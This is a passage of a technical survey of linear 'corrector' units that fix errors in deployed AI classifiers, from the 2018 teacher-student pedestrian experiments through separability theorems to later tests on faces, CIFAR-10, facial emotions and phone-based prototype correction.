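| Projection to 164 dimensions, plus 60 functionals | 340,464 | 1.4 MB |
| Teacher (SqueezeNet) | 725,000 | 2.9 MB |

The rows with a projection match the experiment as the team ran it, because scaling to length 1 requires the whitened vector. With the projection, the add-on is about 170 times the size of the student and nearly half the size of the teacher. Without the scaling step, the 30 units of Algorithm 1 would be 30 times the size of the student, or about 8% of the size of the teacher.

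The units need much less computing time than the student because they run only on patches where the student detects a pedestrian. With the projection, each patch needs about 340,000 multiplications, so 40 patches need about 14 million. The student, scanning 400,000 patches per frame as in 2017, needs about 800 million, not counting the HOG features. Units for false positives would therefore add less than 2%.

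A device with 3 MB to spare could store SqueezeNet and have it check the few dozen reported patches, which would also deal with new kinds of false alarm. But SqueezeNet needs far more multiplications than it has parameters, because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image. The units make the most sense where the teacher is too slow to run on the device, or where the connection to it is expensive or unreliable.

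### The limits of the comparison

The journal paper presents results for one video, with one student and one teacher. It also relies on the student's 55,000 training images of pedestrians, although one of the original complaints about retraining was that it requires access to large training sets. The method in the preprint needed only the covariance matrices of the student's training data. Stored as feature vectors, the 55,000 images take up about 440 MB, while a covariance matrix for 2,016 features takes up about 16 MB. The units can be built elsewhere and then sent to the device, but someone must still have kept the training data to build them.

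ARM supplied all the data for the experiments. The Nottingham clip is public, but the paper does not point to a public copy of the training images, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the test. The paper shows that units can improve this student quickly, but it does not test them against distillation or another transfer method, so it does not show whether they work better than the alternatives. Tyukin and Gorban (2019) later applied related methods to false positives in an industrial video surveillance system.

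Faster hardware has since weakened the case for such a simple student. Le, Le and Vo (2026), in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, describe embedded boards that run models with millions of parameters at hundreds of frames per second. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a neural network for detecting fruit took about 6 milliseconds per image on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, whereas in 2017 ResNet-18 needed 10 milliseconds for one patch on a server card.

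Small devices are still short of memory and power. Le and colleagues describe microcontrollers that have less than a megabyte of working memory and run on milliwatts of power. The 30 functionals on raw features might fit on such a device, but the full projection, at four bytes per number, would not fit in its working memory.

Larger devices also still share work with stronger models. In *Adaptive Guidance Semantically Enhanced via Multimodal LLM for Edge-Cloud Object Detection* (2025), a light detector handles an image alone if its average confidence is high enough. Otherwise the system sends the image to a multimodal language model in the cloud. This can help with missed objects and false alarms, but the device needs a connection for every hard image. With knowledge transfer units, the student can keep applying the teacher's past corrections offline.

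## Wider uses, weaker assumptions and later tests, 2018 to 2026

Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin (2018), in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, proposed going beyond one teacher correcting one student to communities of AI systems that would label cases for one another and pass on corrections with as little human help as possible.

### Communities of AI systems and their auditor

Each member of such a community is a local expert, good at one part of the problem. In the simplest version, an expert has two outputs, one for each possible answer, and the gap between them measures its confidence. For a new, unlabelled case, the most confident expert gives the answer, or the few most confident ones vote. The idea of dividing a problem among small experts dates from 1991, when two groups published it independently. One group included Gorban, and the other included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural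 networks.

The expert that decides a case then acts as the teacher. Any expert that gave a different answer, or the same answer with too little confidence, receives a corrector. Teacher and student can also label a large set of simulated inputs and compare their answers.

Correctors accumulate under this arrangement, so Gorban and colleagues added a stage they called interiorisation. The expert with all its correctors becomes the teacher, the same expert without them becomes the student, and ordinary retraining moves the corrections into the student's weights. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) later explained why this is necessary in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*. Each corrector uses up some of the benefit of high dimension, so the next one may be less likely to work. They compared the effect to technical debt. An owner who can never retrain a system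 can't undo this effect, even though the method is meant for such owners.

The community also has no internal way to stop the correctors from spreading a confident mistake to experts that had been right. The plan therefore includes an "ultimate auditor" outside the loop, which can be a human inspector, a separate AI system with additional skills, or the real consequences of the community's decisions. Gorban and colleagues expected the experts to adapt to gradual change by themselves, but wanted the auditor to catch collective errors and sudden changes in the environment. In the 2017 pedestrian experiment, the team filled this role itself when it traced the student's new false alarms to ResNet-18.

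The 2018 paper describes this design but does not test a working community. Most of the paper is mathematics that addresses the main objection to correctors.

### Dropping the i.i.d. assumption

The first separation theorems assumed independent and identically distributed data. Gorban and colleagues credit Hinton with the remark that real data are far from this, because the points people care about seem to come from different distributions.

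Their reply was a weaker condition called smeared absolute continuity, or SmAC. It rules out distributions that put a lot of probability into a tiny volume. Formally, there must be constants A > 0, C > 0 and B between 0 and 1, the same for every dimension n and every number of points M. Take any convex set S whose volume is at most $A^n$ times that of the unit ball $\mathbb{B}_n$. Then each point $x_i$ must satisfy

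$$P\bigl(x_i \in \mathbb{B}_n \setminus S \;\big|\; \text{positions of all the other points}\bigr) \;\ge\; 1 - CB^n$$

Under the SmAC condition, the points may depend on one another and come from different distributions, but knowing where all the others are does not reveal a tiny convex region where the next one is likely to fall. Gorban and colleagues proved that under this condition, with probability above 1 − δ, a plane can separate each point from all the others as long as the number of points $M$ in $n$ dimensions satisfies $M \le ab^n$, where a and b depend only on δ and the constants in the condition.

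In one of their examples, any set of points satisfies SmAC after each point is shifted randomly within a small ball of radius ε, even if the original points were crowded into a few clusters or lay in a space of very low dimension. Successive video frames could therefore satisfy the condition, provided that the small differences between them spread over all n directions. If the differences lie along only a few directions, the next point falls in a flat set with no volume, and the condition fails.

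The guarantee is weak, though. The proof limits b to 1.05, so for a uniform distribution in a ball and a 1% chance of failure, it covers at most 86 points in 200 dimensions, while the original theorem covers 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions. In the example with small random movements and ε = 0.1, by the same calculation, the guarantee needs about 11,000 dimensions to cover a thousand points.

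A harder problem is that nobody can check SmAC on a real data set. The condition concerns a family of distributions, one for each n, whereas a real system has a single n. For a single n, a large enough C makes the right-hand side negative, and every distribution passes. All the useful information is in the constants, which a sample does not reveal. The theorem also proves only that a separating plane exists, and the one-pass Fisher formula needs a stricter limit on the density to find one.

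In practice, SmAC has become the rule of thumb that the theorems hold if the distribution has no heavy tails and no small set has a large probability. Lobachevsky University (2024), where Gorban and Tyukin have worked, gave this rule in a September 2024 presentation that also included the 2018 teacher and student scheme.

### Counting clusters instead of points

The 2021 paper starts from a theorem that requires only the new point to be random, so the existing points can have any arrangement. With a Fisher rule threshold of α, a new point x fails to separate from an existing point y only when x lands in a ball of radius $\|y\|/(2\alpha)$ centred at $y/(2\alpha)$. With α = 0.8, this ball has at most $0.625^n$ of the unit ball's volume. In 100 dimensions, x is separable from $6.85 \times 10^{13}$ points with 99% probability, even if its density is up to 37,600 times the uniform density in places.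 The correct cases for a corrector can therefore be arranged in any way, as long as the error comes from a distribution that is spread out enough.

But errors often come in dense clusters, and a dense cluster is a small volume with a large probability. Gorban and colleagues therefore replaced points with granules, small balls of radius R that each contain a whole cluster. How the data are distributed inside a granule no longer matters. A new granule with a random centre separates from all the existing ones with probability above 1 − δ if their number is below

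$$\frac{\delta}{C}\left(\frac{r}{\xi}\right)^n, \qquad \xi = \frac{1}{2\alpha} + R\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here r and C limit how densely the centres bunch together, and ξ must be smaller than r. The table gives the permitted number of granules for a 99% guarantee with α = r = 0.9 and C = 1. The middle column comes from the paper, and the other two are hand calculations from the formula.

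| Dimensions | Single points (R = 0) | R = 0.1 | R = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 million | 30 | none |
| 100 | $9 \times 10^{18}$ | 93,000 | none |
| 200 | $8 \times 10^{39}$ | $9 \times 10^{11}$ | 5 |

The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the clusters and disappears above a radius of about 0.16. Further theorems cover clusters that are long in a few directions and thin in the rest, which is probably more realistic. These theorems require the position of a cluster to remain uncertain even when its orientation is known. For example, a long cluster that points straight out from the centre of the data may not be separable even from the centre.

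To apply these results to a particular data set, an engineer would need to know how large the clusters are and how their centres are distributed. K-means is not enough to establish this, because it returns clusters whether or not the data have any. Gorban and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, there are never enough high-dimensional data to determine their distribution. They therefore also developed a version for infinitely many dimensions that doesn't use probabilities, but it gives no figure for a system with 200 dimensions. The same geometry also makes high-dimensional AI systems more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their inputs.

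### Thousands of errors on a small processor

While the theory was developing, the team met a practical case with far more errors than the 2018 method was designed for. *Blessing of dimensionality at the edge* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-month trial at a major UK airport. Cameras at the boarding-pass and security gates detected passengers' faces, and a server used these detections to work out how long people had queued. False detections risked slowing the server as the system grew. They also differed from camera to camera, so it made sense to remove them at the camera.

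For data protection reasons, the published experiment used street footage from Montreal instead. The student was the Haar face detector from OpenCV, a free software library, and the teacher was MTCNN, a more accurate neural network. MTCNN confirmed 21,896 of the student's detections and rejected 9,372. The team turned each detection into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and reduced these to 200 principal components. They built the corrector from half the detections and tested it on the other half.

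A single Fisher discriminant removed about 90% of the false detections and lost about 5% of the true ones. By hand calculation, this raised the share of correct detections in the test half from 70% to about 96%. Building the discriminant took about three minutes on a laptop. *Bringing the Blessing of Dimensionality to the Edge*, a shorter paper by Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues on the same experiment, gives the same figures. It also reports a running time of under 1 millisecond per detection on an ARM Cortex-A53, a small processor for embedded devices.

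The corrector did much better on held-out errors than the pedestrian units of 2018, which had barely improved precision. It had several thousand errors to learn from, compared with about 700. It also worked differently, using a plane to separate two large, overlapping groups with slightly different averages rather than to cut off a few rare points. Suppose each group fills a ball of radius 1 and the centres are 0.3 apart. In two dimensions, the balls overlap almost completely. In 200 dimensions, a plane halfway between the centres misclassifies at most about 10% of each group, and in 1,000 dimensions almost nothing. However, the shorter paper does not report whether the split kept neighbouring frames apart, so the test half may contain many of the same faces and false alarms as the training half.

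The longer paper also changed how the units work together. In the 2018 method, any unit could override the student. The new version finds the error cluster nearest to the new case and applies only that cluster's discriminant, so a correct answer has fewer chances of triggering a false correction. With 100 clusters, this version clearly outperformed the single discriminant on the faces but needed more computing time.

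A second test, on a milling machine, was much smaller. Tyukin and colleagues used electrical and mechanical measurements to predict whether a part would pass inspection. They trained on nine runs and tested on three, and the averaged scores identified the one failed run among the three. Three runs are too few to say much about accuracy.

### A new class in just over a second

Gorban and colleagues used the nearest-cluster rule again in 2021, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network on nine of the classes, which took about ten and a half hours on a laptop, and then built a set of correctors to recognise the tenth, trucks. Building the correctors took 1.32 seconds with ten clusters and 20 principal components. More clusters brought little benefit. With 300 clusters and 300 components, performance collapsed because each discriminant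 had only about 170 examples.

The team also built correctors to predict the network's mistakes on the original nine classes. These caught about 70% of the mistakes but also flagged about 30% of the correct answers. The network was right on 73% of the test images, so out of 9,000 images the correctors would catch roughly 1,700 mistakes and flag nearly 2,000 correct answers. That might be good enough for sending doubtful cases to a person, but not for overriding the network automatically.

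The theorems may not explain these results. In 20 dimensions, the theorem for single points covers only 121 points, and the training set had 50,000. Gorban and colleagues suggested that the data form a small number of clusters, which would reduce the count. The classes may also just have different averages, as in the face experiment. Gorban's group did not present correctors as a replacement for deeper retraining.

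### Guarantees without a known distribution

By 2024, the group had found a way to bound errors without making assumptions about the data's distribution. *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of error in a corrected system. The bounds hold for samples of limited size, and an owner can calculate them from the corrector's training data alone. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Gorban and Allison, 2024), a preprint from the same group, describes the correctors as auxiliary maps that moderate an existing classifier's decisions.

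A guarantee can hold without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Suppose a corrector catches 90% of 1,000 independent errors that its designer held back for testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, it will catch at least 86% of future errors from the same source, with 95% confidence. This holds however the errors are arranged in space, even if they form clusters. Such a guarantee is more useful to an engineer than one based on SmAC, because it depends on a count instead of on constants that nobody can measure.

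The corrector can also make the system abstain when an answer looks unsafe. This reduces errors but leaves some cases undecided, and an automatic system then needs somewhere to send them.

Hinton's objection still partly applies, because the bounds allow for only one kind of drift, in which some classes become more or less common. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of one class and 10% of another, its overall error rate is 6% when the classes are equally common and 9.2% when the second makes up 90% of cases. The owner can calculate this in advance, but has to update the corrector if the images within a class change. Tyukin and colleagues also applied the method beyond pedestrian detection, to image classification with little training data and to moderating the answers of large language models without fine-tuning them.

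### Restoring a missing emotion

Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025), in *Error Correction in Multiclass Image Classification of Facial Emotion on Unbalanced Samples*, tested correctors on a harder task. They took 15,339 photographs of faces showing seven emotions and trained a neural network on only six of the emotions. They then used a corrector to determine, from the network's internal signals, whether a face showed the seventh. They repeated the test, leaving out each emotion in turn.

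Lebedev and colleagues used gradient boosting for this corrector instead of a linear unit. Gradient boosting builds many decision trees one after another, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the corrector on a quarter of the photographs, which the network had not seen in its own training.

| Missing emotion | Examples for the corrector | Recognised with corrector | Recognised by network trained on all seven | Rise in false positives |
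|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1,477 | 77% | 90% | 9.5 points |
| Neutral | 791 | 59% | 90% | 7.2 points |
| Sadness | 616 | 24% | 78% | 2.3 points |
| Surprise | 426 | 51% | 78% | 1.5 points |
| Anger | 216 | 20% | 67% | 0.2 points |
| Disgust | 208 | 48% | 74% | 2.9 points |
| Fear | 101 | 24% | 43% | 0.1 points |

The corrector did worse than the fully trained network on every emotion, and Lebedev and colleagues concluded that correction is generally less effective than complete retraining. The number of examples doesn't explain the differences between emotions, since the corrector did twice as well on disgust as on sadness with a third as many examples.

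The correctors left most of the network's correct answers on the other six emotions unchanged. The corrector for happiness turned 12% of the correct answers on sadness and 10% of those on anger into errors. The corrector for fear introduced almost no errors, but it found only a quarter of the frightened faces.

Restoring a whole missing class is a much bigger task than removing occasional errors, so the result isn't direct evidence against the 2018 units. It does suggest that a more powerful corrector can't easily make up for something the network never learned. The fully trained network also had the advantage of about twice as many examples of each emotion as the corrector. Lebedev and colleagues argue that building a corrector takes far fewer resources than retraining a network, but they give no timings.

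### Prototypes and distillation

Paramonov, Tsalikidis and colleagues at Samsung and the Greek research centre CERTH took a different approach to correction on a phone in *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025). Their classifier stores three typical feature vectors, called prototypes, for each class instead of using a fixed final layer. It gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype. When the phone misclassifies an image, the user types in the right label, and the phone stores that image's feature vector as another prototype.

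On Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, the system started with 90.6% accuracy. One labelled example per class corrected 51% of the errors and made 0.018% of the correct answers wrong. Ten examples per class corrected 91% and made 0.24% wrong. Some of this improvement may be circular, because the labelled images come from the same misclassified set used to measure it, and a stored image always matches itself. Food-101 has 1,000 images per class, and the team tested on 15% of them, so there were about 14 errors per class. Images matching themselves could therefore account for at most 7 of the 51 percentage points with one label per class, but for most of the 91 with ten.

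The mathematics is close to that of the single unit in the 2018 test on missed pedestrians, except that a prototype competes with other prototypes instead of having a fixed threshold. A prototype also has a label, so it determines both when the system changes its answer and what the new answer is. But the phone's model has to be built around prototypes from the start, whereas a linear unit can be added alongside a system whose design nobody can change.

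Prototypes work well only with good features, which in this system come from a teacher. Paramonov and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, a large vision model, on food images, then used distillation to train the phone's small network to reproduce its feature vectors. Without the teacher, the small network had a base accuracy of 82.6%, and one example per class corrected only 0.6% of its errors. Distillation therefore transfers a way of representing images that helps with cases nobody has yet flagged, while a linear unit transfers only the teacher's labels for particular errors. The process required a training set, access to the teacher's internal features, and 100 passes through the data on a graphics card for each of the two models, and it changed weights throughout the small network. Adapters, small sets of trained weights added inside a model, take less computation to train and can hold a more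 complex skill than a single threshold can. However, each adapter is made for the layers of a particular model, so using it in a model with a different design requires conversion or further training.
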